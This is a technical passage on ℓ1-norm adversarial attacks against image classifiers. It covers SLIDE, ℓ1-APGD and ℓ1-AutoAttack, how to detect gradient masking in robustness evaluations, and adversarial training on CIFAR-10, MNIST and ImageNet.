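They also prove a lower bound of (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The paper's main text then repeats the bound with −1 in place of +1, but the proof supports +1. It adds up, for m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the probability that the first m coordinates don't have enough room for the whole budget:

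- For m up to ε, the probability is 1, because no coordinate has more than 1 unit of room. This contributes ⌊ε⌋ + 1.
- For m between ε and 2ε, the probability is at least ½, because the combined room is distributed symmetrically around m/2, which is at most ε. This contributes at least (⌊2ε⌋ − ⌊ε⌋)/2.

For ε = 12, the two parts add up to 13 + 6 = 19. The general formula gives 18.5 because it allows for rounding when the budget isn't a whole number. Either version of the formula gives a value far above 1, so the misprint doesn't affect the conclusion.

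Real images differ from uniform noise. In an image made only of 0s and 1s, every coordinate that can move can change by a full 1, so an ℓ1 budget of 12 would change exactly 12 coordinates.

### How far this justifies SLIDE

At its usual setting, SLIDE moves 31 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, close to the 25 calculated for ε = 12. Croce and Hein say their result justifies SLIDE's heuristic "at least partially".

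The tuning of SLIDE also suggests that the number of coordinates depends on the budget. For ImageNet, with ε = 60, they settled on moving 0.1% of the coordinates instead of 1%. At 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 151 coordinates, near the predicted 121, whereas 1% would be about 1,505.

However, this calculation assumes a single step that uses the whole budget. SLIDE's steps at ε = 12 had a size of 3.06, and a range-aware step of that size from a random image would change only about seven coordinates. The pixel range alone therefore explains why SLIDE should move several coordinates at once, but not why it should move 31. The further benefit must come from dense steps being less sensitive to curvature and outdated gradients.

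Experiments support the denser step. SLIDE did worse with about nine coordinates per step than with 31 on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 models. Much denser steps were worse still. On an ℓ∞-trained model by Engstrom and colleagues, SLIDE reduced robust accuracy to 34.0% with three coordinates per step, 14.2% with 31 and 59.4% with 307.

The range-aware step also moves each coordinate as far as it can go, instead of moving all of them by the same amount. The best number of coordinates for SLIDE to move also depended on how the model was trained. Three of the four models trained on ℓ1 perturbations were weakest when SLIDE moved 3% of the coordinates, while most of the other models were weakest when it moved 1%.

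### How ℓ1-APGD works

ℓ1-APGD doesn't use the range-aware step directly. Croce and Hein argue that changing only about 2ε coordinates at a time would be too slow for an attack with few iterations. They keep SLIDE's form of step, which moves k coordinates by equal amounts, and adjust both k and the step size during the run. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

The attack starts with k equal to a fifth of all coordinates and a step size of ε. It then makes two adjustments after every 4% of the iterations, which is every fourth iteration in a run of 100:

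- It counts the coordinates changed in the best perturbation so far, meaning the one with the highest loss, and sets k to that number divided by 1.5.
- If the new k is at least 95% of the old one, it divides the step size by 1.5, but never goes below ε/10. Otherwise it sets the step size back to ε and resumes from the best point.

Suppose that at the first check the best perturbation changes 450 coordinates. The attack sets k to 300, which is well below the initial 614, so the step size stays at 12 and the search resumes from the best point. Later, the best perturbation changes only 60 coordinates and k is 40. If it still changes 60 coordinates at the next three checks, the step size falls to 8, then 5.3, then 3.6.

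A falling k means the search is still finding sparser perturbations, and large steps let it reach new parts of the allowed set. When k stops falling, the sparsity has roughly stabilised, and smaller steps refine the perturbation. Towards the end, k averages somewhere around 2ε, although the algorithm doesn't enforce this.

Dividing by 1.5 also keeps k below the number of coordinates already changed, which helps to avoid the deadlock that can stop SLIDE.

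Croce and Hein add a second version that starts with larger budgets. It spends 30% of the iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, 30% in one of radius 2ε and the last 40% in the ball of radius ε. Only the last phase produces valid adversarial examples. Each later phase starts from the best point so far, projected onto the smaller set. The perturbations with the highest loss probably change few coordinates and so lie on thin edges of the ℓ1 ball, which a search may need many steps to find. The same perturbations lie in the interior of a larger ball, where the search can approach them from any side.

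Croce and Hein compared the two versions on two models, one trained on ℓ1 perturbations and one on ℓ2, and the larger budgets helped on both. Even the single-budget version, with 25 iterations, reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy on both models than SLIDE or the random-k attack did with 100.

### Robust accuracy after 100 iterations

The main comparison used the same 12 CIFAR-10 models and budget of 12 as the comparison of SLIDE with EAD, with 1,000 test images. Each attack ran for 100 iterations, except EAD, which ran for 900. ℓ1-APGD maximised cross-entropy and was run in the version with larger starting budgets. The table gives robust accuracy for six of the models, labelled by first author and the perturbations used in training.

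| Model | SLIDE | EAD | ALMA | Brendel-Bethge | FAB | ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (Croce) | 66.6% | 64.6% | 65.0% | 62.4% | 67.5% | 61.3% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ (Maini) | 53.2% | 51.6% | 55.4% | 50.7% | 54.6% | 49.7% |
| ℓ2 (Augustin) | 48.8% | 48.9% | 50.7% | 42.1% | 50.4% | 37.1% |
| ℓ2 (Rice) | 32.3% | 37.7% | 45.2% | 35.2% | 37.0% | 27.1% |
| ℓ∞ (Carmon) | 19.7% | 25.1% | 18.4% | 18.7% | 31.1% | 13.1% |
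| ℓ∞ (Engstrom) | 14.2% | 14.5% | 19.4% | 12.2% | 20.9% | 8.0% |

ℓ1-APGD was the strongest white-box attack on 11 of the 12 models. The exception has masked gradients. Over the other 11, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 5.6 points more than SLIDE.

Its lead over the second-best attack was between 0.5 and 1.4 points on the four models trained with ℓ1 perturbations, and between 3.8 and 5.3 points on the seven others. Using an older attack therefore weakens an evaluation most when it tests an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 defence against ℓ1 perturbations.

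ℓ1-APGD still beat SLIDE on the same 11 models when SLIDE used the best of five settings for the number of coordinates, chosen separately for each model. On ImageNet, with a budget of 60, ℓ1-APGD reduced an ℓ∞-trained model's accuracy to 6.3%, compared with 9.5% for Brendel-Bethge and 11.5% for the tuned SLIDE. On an ℓ2-trained ImageNet model, its lead was less than one percentage point.

### Results with ten times the computation

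In the longer runs, the older attacks in the table had ten times as many iterations, and SLIDE and Brendel-Bethge used the extra iterations for restarts. ℓ1-APGD used five runs of 100 iterations each on cross-entropy and five on the targeted DLR loss. "Older attacks combined" counts an image as correctly classified only if EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, Brendel-Bethge and the Pointwise Attack all failed on it.

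| Model | SLIDE | EAD | ALMA | Brendel-Bethge | ℓ1-APGD, both losses | Older attacks combined | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (Croce) | 65.9% | 63.3% | 61.4% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ (Maini) | 51.7% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% | 46.8% | 46.5% |
| ℓ2 (Augustin) | 41.5% | 46.0% | 42.9% | 32.9% | 31.1% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| ℓ2 (Rice) | 28.1% | 33.9% | 32.4% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
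| ℓ∞ (Carmon) | 13.6% | 26.2% | 13.6% | 10.4% | 8.3% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| ℓ∞ (Engstrom) | 8.7% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

With restarts, Brendel-Bethge performed nearly as well as ℓ1-APGD. On every model except the one with masked gradients, it was at most 2.2 points behind, and on the model trained with ℓ1-APGD it was slightly ahead. It probably did much better here than in AttackBench because Croce and Hein supplied random CIFAR-100 images as its starting points.

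However, Brendel-Bethge is slow. It took 149 seconds for 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, more than five times as long as ℓ1-APGD. On ImageNet it took an hour, compared with about four minutes for ℓ1-APGD.

Even with restarts, SLIDE remained 3.8 to 10.4 points behind ℓ1-APGD on the six models in the table. An extra 900 iterations helped it less than a better step and projection would have. On the ℓ∞-trained Engstrom model, for example, SLIDE left 8.7% robust accuracy after 1,000 iterations, while ℓ1-APGD reached 8.0% in 100.

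The choice of loss made little difference to ℓ1-APGD. Averaged over the 11 models without masked gradients, robust accuracy was 31.2% after five runs on cross-entropy and 31.0% after five runs on targeted DLR. In the ℓ∞ experiments of 2020, the loss had mattered more than the step-size rule. The two sets of models aren't comparable, because the ℓ∞ set included several defences on which cross-entropy gradients vanish. Still, the reversal is what we would expect if the main difficulty in ℓ1 is deciding how to distribute the perturbation budget among pixels.

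### AutoAttack for ℓ1

Croce and Hein built an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack. It runs ℓ1-APGD on both losses as in the table above, then FAB and an ℓ1 version of Square Attack with as much computation as in the original AutoAttack.

The ensemble was at least as strong as the five older attacks combined on 8 of the 12 models, and it used less than half their total computation. On the other four, it was at most 0.7 points weaker. Most of its strength comes from ℓ1-APGD. Adding FAB and Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points on every model except the one with masked gradients.

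Square Attack needed the most adaptation. Its random search keeps any proposed change that reduces the correct class's lead. For ℓ1, each proposal moves budget between two square windows in the image. It removes the perturbation from one and adds the freed budget, plus any unused budget, to the other.

Clipping the proposal to the pixel range, as the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions do, worked poorly. Croce and Hein instead triple the perturbation and project it exactly onto the allowed set, which makes it sparser. For example, with a budget of 0.4 and enough room in the pixel range, tripling (0.3, 0.1) gives (0.9, 0.3). The projection then subtracts 0.5 from each entry and sets the negative result to zero, leaving (0.4, 0).

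On the ℓ∞-trained Engstrom model, ℓ1-Square Attack reduced accuracy to 28.0%, compared with 57.6% for the Pointwise Attack and 69.3% for ZO-ADMM, which estimates gradients from queries. ZO-ADMM usually found adversarial examples, but it couldn't bring them within the ℓ1 budget in 5,000 queries.

Shirian and colleagues later attacked an undefended network on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 4. The full ℓ1-AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5% of them, one 100-step run of ℓ1-APGD on 96.2% and FMN on 95.7%, so using either single attack lowered the success rate by 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points.

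### ℓ1 attacks from 2024 to 2026

Newer comparisons still place ℓ1-APGD among the strongest ℓ1 attacks, but not always first. In AttackBench, PDPGD was ahead on CIFAR-10 and less than a point behind on ImageNet, where ℓ1-APGD took three times as long. Cinà and colleagues attribute the longer runtime to ℓ1-APGD's original code and to the repeated runs it needs to find a minimum distance. Those repeated runs are unnecessary when the budget is fixed in advance.

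Shirian and colleagues found larger differences between models. The table gives the success rates of attacks on undefended models after 100 steps, counting only images the models had classified correctly, with a budget of 4 on CIFAR and 20 on ImageNet.

| Model | ℓ1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 97.4% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
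| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 86.3% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 63.5% | 71.1% | 76.0% |

On the vision transformer, ℓ1-APGD was the weakest of the three. Capping the change to each coordinate helped it slightly at 4/255 and more at 32/255, where its success rate rose to 78.75%, higher than FMN's without a cap.

Part of this is due to luck in a single run. On ResNet-50, Shirian and colleagues repeated ℓ1-APGD from different random starts on 700 images. Going from one run to five raised the success rate from 88.7% to 92.4% without a cap and from 92.7% to 94.4% with a cap of 64/255, so one capped run did as well as five uncapped ones.

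An evaluator can therefore replace some restarts with capped runs without using more compute. This may help less on defended models. On two ℓ∞-trained transformers, ℓ1-APGD lost more than 5% of its successes with every cap that Shirian and colleagues tried.

The cap on each pixel's change has to be part of the projection at every step. On a CIFAR-10 model, when the attacks ran without the cap and the finished perturbation was clipped to 16/255, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 46.7% of images and FMN on 3.8%. With the cap enforced during the search, both succeeded on about 92%. FMN probably does so badly with clipping because it stops just past the decision boundary, where removing almost any of the perturbation restores the original label. As in the older ℓ1 attacks, clipping at the end frees part of the budget when the search can no longer use it elsewhere.

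Another recent attack, *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026), tries to steer the allocation directly. It measures how strongly each location affects the correct class's logit on the clean image, then adds a loss term that rewards changes at locations of above-average importance and penalises changes elsewhere. Its setting differs from the usual one in that the budget averages 4/255 per coordinate, an ℓ1 size of about 48 on CIFAR-10, and each coordinate can change by at most around 12/255. An attack therefore has to change roughly a third of the image to use the whole budget.

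On ten defended models, the extra term raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of three other attacks under the same limits. Those three attacks placed only about 11% of their perturbation in the most important tenth of locations, barely more than an even spread would, while the new attack placed 19% to 30% there. Shirian and Vadaei report that a version of ℓ1-APGD adapted to their setting remains stronger than their attack.

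## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one. The measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to look for signs of a failed search.

Sometimes an attack fails because it uses the model's gradients badly, even though they are informative. The risk of mistaking this for robustness is greatest in ℓ1, then ℓ2, then ℓ∞, because the gap between plain PGD and the best known attack shrinks in that order. An ℓ1 attack must also set how many coordinates to move in each step, a choice that ℓ∞ attacks don't have. A poor choice can make a model look several times as robust, as it did when SLIDE was run on the ℓ∞-trained Engstrom model.

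In other cases the gradients themselves are useless, which is gradient masking, and better tuning may not help.

### Published ℓ1 claims, tested again

Croce and Hein set five published claims of ℓ1 robustness on CIFAR-10 beside the results of ℓ1-AutoAttack at a budget of 12.

| Model | Trained to resist | Claimed | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 81.18% | 15.1% |
| Xu and Yang | ℓ∞ | 59.63% | 7.6% |
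| Madaan and colleagues | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, average loss | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, combined steps | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 53.0% | 46.5% |

The three models trained partly on ℓ1 perturbations lost between 3 and 7 points. The two trained only for ℓ∞ lost 52 and 66.

The largest drop should be treated with some caution. Kim and colleagues couldn't share their models for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein trained a new one with the official code. It matched the published ℓ∞ robustness but not the published clean accuracy. Still, the new model classified only 81.9% of clean images correctly, so a robust accuracy of 81.18% would mean that an ℓ1 attack had almost no effect on it. A difference in budget is also unlikely to explain the two large drops, because the models' robust accuracies were only 30.1% and 21.0% at a budget of 8.

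SLIDE, an attack from 2019, was enough to expose these claims. One run of 100 iterations reduced accuracy to 25.1% on the retrained model and 18.2% on Xu and Yang's, which accounts for most of both drops.

### Threshold filters on MNIST

The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network that withstood ℓ2 PGD but not the Boundary Attack is a clear case of gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh attacked it with perturbations of up to 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1. The gradient attacks were PGD in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and SLIDE in ℓ1, each with 100 steps and 40 restarts. The gradient-free attacks were Boundary Attack++ in ℓ∞, the Boundary Attack in ℓ2 and the Pointwise Attack in ℓ1. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images.

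| Norm | Undefended, gradient attack | Undefended, gradient-free | ℓ∞-trained, gradient attack | ℓ∞-trained, gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 13.0% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| ℓ2 | 11.0% | 31.0% | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| ℓ1 | 13.0% | 72.1% | 66.9% | 15.0% |

The gradient attack is stronger in every norm on the undefended network, as expected, since it has more information. On the ℓ∞-trained network, it is still stronger in ℓ∞ but far weaker in ℓ2 and ℓ1.

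The ℓ∞-trained network still classified 11.3% of images correctly under all the ℓ2 attacks and 12.1% under all the ℓ1 attacks. The figures for the undefended network were 8.5% and 12.4%, so training on ℓ∞ perturbations had added almost no robustness in the other two norms at these budgets. Yet judged by ℓ2 PGD alone, the ℓ∞-trained network would appear more robust than the ℓ2-trained one, which classified 71.8% of images correctly under all the ℓ2 attacks.

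Tramèr and Boneh traced the failure to the network's first layer. Nearly all its filters had very small weights, but three had a single large weight and acted as thresholds on one pixel, with outputs of the form

α · max(x − 0.3, 0) or α · max(x − 0.7, 0).

In the original network by Mądry and colleagues, which has the same structure, one of these filters has α = 1.34 and a threshold of 0.3. Its output is 0 for pixel values up to 0.3, then rises to 0.94 for a white pixel.

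Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to at least 0.7, so it never switches any of these filters on or off. Within the ℓ∞ ball the loss is smooth, though rather flat, and PGD can increase it.

With an ℓ2 budget of 2, an attacker can raise four black pixels to 1, or 44 to just above 0.3. With an ℓ1 budget of 10, the attacker can raise ten to 1, or 33 to just above 0.3. Pixels above the 0.3 threshold switch on their filters, which can change the label. But a filter's gradient is zero until its pixel passes the threshold, so the attacker can't use it to tell which of the hundreds of black pixels are worth changing.

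Forty restarts didn't solve the problem, probably because nearly every run started with the same filters switched off. A random perturbation of ℓ2 length 2, spread over 784 pixels, changes a typical pixel by 2/√784, or about 0.07, so hardly any pixel passes the 0.3 threshold. The Boundary Attack, which walks along the decision boundary, doesn't need a gradient to cross that threshold.

For one image in each norm, Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss over combinations of the PGD perturbation and the gradient-free one. The loss rose in sharp steps, and the successful direction was at right angles to the direction PGD had followed. Two images are too few to establish the explanation, but the pattern in the table also supports it.

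Li and colleagues' earlier explanation was that the network's gradients are very small. Tramèr and Boneh object that this doesn't explain why gradient attacks work in ℓ∞. Also, PGD normalises its steps, so small gradients alone shouldn't stop it unless they round to zero.

The filters depend on a dataset of nearly black-and-white images and a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, SLIDE was stronger than the Pointwise Attack on every model, so the same comparison gave no sign of masking. The MNIST case also doesn't mean that ℓ∞ attacks are immune to masking. The thresholds match the ℓ∞ budget because the network learned them to resist ℓ∞ attacks.

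### A defence that masks gradients in every norm

Xiao and colleagues designed a network to have misleading gradients. Its activation function, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, making the network's output jump. The gradient describes how the loss changes between these jumps, but it doesn't account for the jumps.

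Gradient attacks fail on this defence in ℓ∞ as well. Xiao and colleagues reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for an adversarially trained version. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked that version with 400 steps of PGD instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

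Tramèr and colleagues then estimated the average slope of the loss around each point from 20,000 random perturbations. Averaging smooths out the jumps and leaves the overall direction in which the loss rises. After 100 steps using these estimates, accuracy was 0.16%. The attack takes about two million model evaluations per image, far more than a standard attack, but the sign step and the clipping didn't need to change. The ℓ∞ norm makes it simple to turn a gradient into a step, but this doesn't help if the gradient is wrong.

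Croce and Hein ran ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 12 on another network with the same activation function. The network classified 79.4% of clean images correctly. The longer runs used about ten times as much computation, and for ℓ1-APGD they also used a second loss.

| ℓ1 attack | Short run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| ALMA | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 72.6% | 59.3% |
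| EAD | 44.9% | 34.4% |
| ℓ1-APGD | 41.4% | 27.2% |
| Pointwise Attack | 36.2% | none |
| SLIDE | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| ℓ1-Square Attack | 20.2% | none |

On one model, the gradient-free ℓ1-Square Attack was the strongest single attack. On the other 11 models in the comparison, it was always weaker than ℓ1-APGD, usually by a wide margin. For instance, an ℓ2-trained model by Rice and colleagues kept 50.3% accuracy under ℓ1-Square Attack but only 27.1% under ℓ1-APGD.

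Even the 16.9% accuracy that remained under the full ℓ1-AutoAttack may overstate this network's robustness. The averaged attack reduced a similar network's accuracy almost to zero in ℓ∞, but Tramèr and colleagues didn't run it in ℓ1.

Other defences produce the same pattern in ℓ∞. Dong and colleagues tested ADP, an ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions, at 8/255. The basic iterative method left it with 12.2% accuracy, while NATTACK, which learns a distribution of promising perturbations from the model's scores, left it with 2.4%. On the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, the two attacks left nearly the same accuracy, 48.3% and 48.6%.

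On ordinary adversarially trained models, a result from a simple ℓ∞ attack is more trustworthy than one from an equally simple ℓ1 attack. This advantage does not hold for models with masked gradients, as the original AutoAttack results showed.

### Checks for a failed search

The easiest check is to run the same attack for longer and from more starting points. A large drop in accuracy means that the original run hadn't converged. The paper that introduced ADP, for example, used ten steps of size ε/10, which can move a coordinate by at most ε. After PGD's random start, a coordinate may need to move by up to 2ε. This would explain why, as Tramèr and colleagues noticed, the basic iterative method tended to beat PGD in that paper, although the two differ only in that the basic iterative method starts from the clean image. Tramèr and colleagues also say that attacking each image several times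 can raise the success rate by 10% or more.

If accuracy stays the same when the attack runs longer, the attack may have converged on a poor solution. ALMA left the k-winners-take-all network with 74.5% accuracy after 100 iterations and 75.0% after 1,000, though the longer run also used a different setting, which may explain its slightly worse result. Plotting the loss over the run can reveal more than the final accuracy, since wild fluctuations like those in the 400-step PGD run suggest that the gradients are unreliable.

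Another check is to vary the step size and, in ℓ1, the number of coordinates changed per step. The k-winners-take-all network's accuracy under SLIDE was 28.2% when the attack changed three coordinates per step, 33.3% with the usual 31 and 45.4% with 307. This was the only one of 12 models on which the sparsest setting worked best. With three coordinates, each changes by about 1, its whole range, which may carry the search past the region where the gradient is misleading. An unusual best setting is therefore a reason to suspect gradient masking, but not proof of it. Attacks that adapt their own settings reduce the need for this check but don't remove it. On this network, ℓ1-APGD did worse than SLIDE did at four of the five SLIDE settings Croce and Hein tried.

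Trying a second loss can expose an attack failure that no step size would fix. A defence by Pang and colleagues assigns each image to the class whose fixed centre is nearest to the image's features. Its largest logit is close to 0 and the others are near −200, so cross-entropy works badly as the attack's loss. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. The division changes no prediction, so the drop was a sign that the original attack was failing. Tramèr and colleagues then minimised the squared distance to the centre of each wrong class in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

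They also distinguish a loss that is hard to optimise from one that is a poor proxy for success. Even a perfect optimiser of the second kind can return an image that the defence handles correctly. Of the 13 defences they broke, they list changing or repairing the loss as important for seven, and trying other ways of optimising it for five. Much of the trouble was therefore in the choice of loss, which changing the norm cannot fix.

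### Adding a gradient-free attack

If a gradient-free attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient attacks miss, the gradient attacks have failed on those images. If it finds far more adversarial examples than they do, as on the MNIST network, gradient masking is the likely cause. Gradient-free attacks are usually weaker, so the reverse result is normal and is little evidence either way.

The choice of gradient-free attack matters, especially in ℓ1, where there are fewer to choose from. On the k-winners-take-all network, the Pointwise Attack left 36.2% robust accuracy, slightly more than SLIDE's 33.3%, so an evaluator comparing only those two would have had no sign that SLIDE was overestimating robustness. ℓ1-Square Attack showed that it was by reducing robust accuracy to 20.2%.

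Transferring adversarial examples from another network is a poor substitute for a direct attack. Xiao and colleagues used transfer attacks to check their defence. Tramèr and colleagues reply that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below roughly 50%.

Gradient-free attacks are less useful against defences that add random noise. Dong and colleagues tested one such defence, random self-ensemble, which averages a network's predictions over noise injected into its layers. The basic iterative method, using gradients averaged over the noise, reduced its accuracy to 23.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. NES and SPSA, which estimate gradients from the model's scores, reduced it only to 79.7% and 78.7%, and NATTACK to 48.6%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the noise in the scores, which makes the estimated gradients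 unreliable. Either type of attack alone can therefore greatly overestimate robustness, so the safest figure counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

### Raising the budget until accuracy should be zero

With a large enough budget, no model can be robust, so any accuracy above chance means the attack has failed. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is always enough, because the attacker can set every pixel to 0.5 and turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives all these grey images the same label. With ten equally common classes, that label is right for a tenth of the images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 10%.

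A defence by Verma and Swami, which combines several networks through an error-correcting code, kept nearly 40% accuracy at this budget. Verma and Swami had cited the fall in accuracy towards zero as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion because accuracy never reached zero. They found that the defence applied a sigmoid and several logarithms in a row, which made the gradients numerically unstable. When they removed the unnecessary operations and attacked the logit margin, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each wrong class from five random starts and kept any adversarial example found along the way.

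The grey-image argument also works in the other norms, but only at much larger budgets. Turning a CIFAR-10 image grey can require a perturbation of up to 0.5 × √3072, or about 27.7, in ℓ2 and up to 1,536 in ℓ1. These are 55 and 128 times the usual budgets, compared with 16 times in ℓ∞. An evaluator working in ℓ1 or ℓ2 will normally want to raise the budget gradually and check whether accuracy falls too slowly.

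Under the ALMA attack, raising the ℓ1 budget from 8 to 12 lowered the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy only from 75.3% to 75.0%, but lowered that of the ℓ2-trained model by Rice and colleagues from 51.5% to 32.4%. When accuracy barely falls after the budget grows by 50%, it is more likely that the attack is failing to find adversarial examples than that the model is robust.

Even if an attack reduces a model's accuracy to zero at a large budget, it may still miss adversarial examples that exist at smaller budgets, because a poor search will succeed when adversarial examples are common enough.

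Dong and colleagues recommend publishing whole curves of accuracy against perturbation budget, partly because the ranking of models can change with the budget. In their ℓ∞ tests, the model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was more accurate under attack than the network by Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. The ℓ2 rankings that Scionis and colleagues published in 2026 also shifted with the budget. Dong and colleagues add a second curve, of accuracy against the number of iterations or queries, which shows whether an attack was still improving when it stopped.

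### Choosing the norm and adapting the attack

Tramèr and colleagues tested each defence in a norm for which its authors had claimed robustness. Under this approach, the defender's claim determines the norm, so the evaluator can't switch to another just because its attacks are easier to run. Their account of PGD gives the steepest-ascent step for a general norm, using ℓ∞ as the example. It doesn't rank the norms by difficulty, so it doesn't support preferring ℓ∞ as the easier norm to attack.

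Attacks built for a different norm can help reveal that an attack is underperforming. Xiao and colleagues included ℓ2-minimising versions of DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack in their ℓ∞ tests. These versions may change a few coordinates by more than the ℓ∞ budget allows, so they should leave the model with much higher accuracy than ℓ∞ attacks do. The accuracies were often within a few percentage points of each other, which suggested that the ℓ∞ attacks were underperforming.

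Bafna and colleagues claimed ℓ0 robustness for one of the 13 defences, which compressed each image with a cosine transform and reconstructed it before classification. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, although other researchers had found that changing 25 was enough to make people read a different digit. They tested the defence on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. Tramèr and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 attack on the compression and the classifier together. It needed a median of 14.8 changed pixels, about the same as the 15 reported for an undefended network. Although ℓ0 is awkward for gradient attacks, an existing attack worked once it included the whole defence.

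Most of the 13 defences had already faced attacks that their authors described as adaptive, meaning designed for the defence in question. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the design of such attacks. AutoAttack instead uses the same fixed settings for every model, so evaluators should treat it as a minimum test. It finds many failures with little effort, including most of the apparent ℓ1 robustness of the k-winners-take-all network, but it can't account for every change that a defence makes to the gradients or the loss. The 2026 experiments on LLaVA by Malik and colleagues, who strengthened the procedure around the same APGD attack, illustrate this limit.

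## Choosing an attack for adversarial training

An evaluator can compute thousands of gradients per image because the test runs only once. Adversarial training attacks every image in every epoch, so each attack gets only a few steps. The model also adapts to the perturbations the attack produces, whereas its weights are fixed during evaluation.

Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the worst-case loss, summed over the training images:

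Σ max L(x + δ, y; θ), with the maximum taken over all allowed δ.

An attack approximates each maximum, and the training step then updates the parameters using the loss on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update if the attack finds the true maximum, because the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice, since the attack doesn't find the exact maximum.

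A model can therefore reduce its training loss either by becoming robust or by masking its gradients, so that the attack misses adversarial examples that still exist. On MNIST, masking reduced the loss more. Tramèr and Boneh found that their ℓ∞-trained network, whose gradients are masked in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, had a lower loss under gradient attacks in those norms than the networks trained on those attacks.

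### How many steps training can afford

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained for 80,000 updates of 128 images each, so they attacked about 10 million images. A ten-step attack needs ten gradients per image, plus one to update the parameters, or about 113 million in total. EAD with 9,000 gradients per image would multiply that total by about 800.

"Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" used ten attack steps in ℓ∞ and 20 in ℓ1 when training on CIFAR10, because ten steps of SLIDE, its ℓ1 attack, had been too weak. The ℓ1 run therefore needed almost twice as many gradient computations. On MNIST, the paper used 40 steps in ℓ∞ and 100 in both ℓ1 and ℓ2.

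The ℓ1 attack, SLIDE, also needed a change that has no counterpart in ℓ∞. Its percentile q sets how many coordinates each step moves. When q stayed fixed throughout training, the model overfitted to the attack and was not robust in general. Tramèr and Boneh instead drew q at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack, so a step could move from 614 coordinates at the lowest q to 15 at the highest.

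### Why ℓ1 training fails

Other attempts at ℓ1 training failed more severely. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on the random-k attack with a budget of 12. The model classified 73.3% of clean images correctly and 69.1% under the attack used in training. Salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to black or white without using gradients, reduced accuracy to 35.5%, and all the ℓ1 attacks combined reduced it to 7.9%. Their ℓ2-trained model, trained without ℓ1 perturbations, was 46.6% accurate under the same set of ℓ1 attacks.

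Too few steps can't be the whole explanation, because the training attack used 50 steps. Croce and Hein saw a similar failure when they trained a model with ten-step SLIDE. The model was at first robust to both SLIDE and 100-step ℓ1-APGD. Around the 4,000th training iteration, its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell close to zero, while it remained very robust to SLIDE.

Croce and Hein hypothesise that standard ℓ1 attacks produce perturbations of nearly constant sparsity, so the model is never trained on the rest of the allowed set, but they say they have no final explanation. The table compares five training runs on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under attacks stronger than the one used in training.

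| Training attack | Steps | Coordinates moved per step | Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE, random percentile (Tramèr and Boneh) | 20 | 15 to 614 | 7.84 | 66.2% |
| Random-k (Maini and colleagues) | 50 | 5 to 20 | 12 | 7.9% |
| SLIDE, fixed at 1% (Croce and Hein) | 10 | 31 | 12 | near 0% |
| SLIDE, fixed at 5% (Croce and Hein) | 10 | 154 | 12 | about 50% |
| ℓ1-APGD (Croce and Hein) | 10 | 154 at first, then adaptive | 12 | about 60% |

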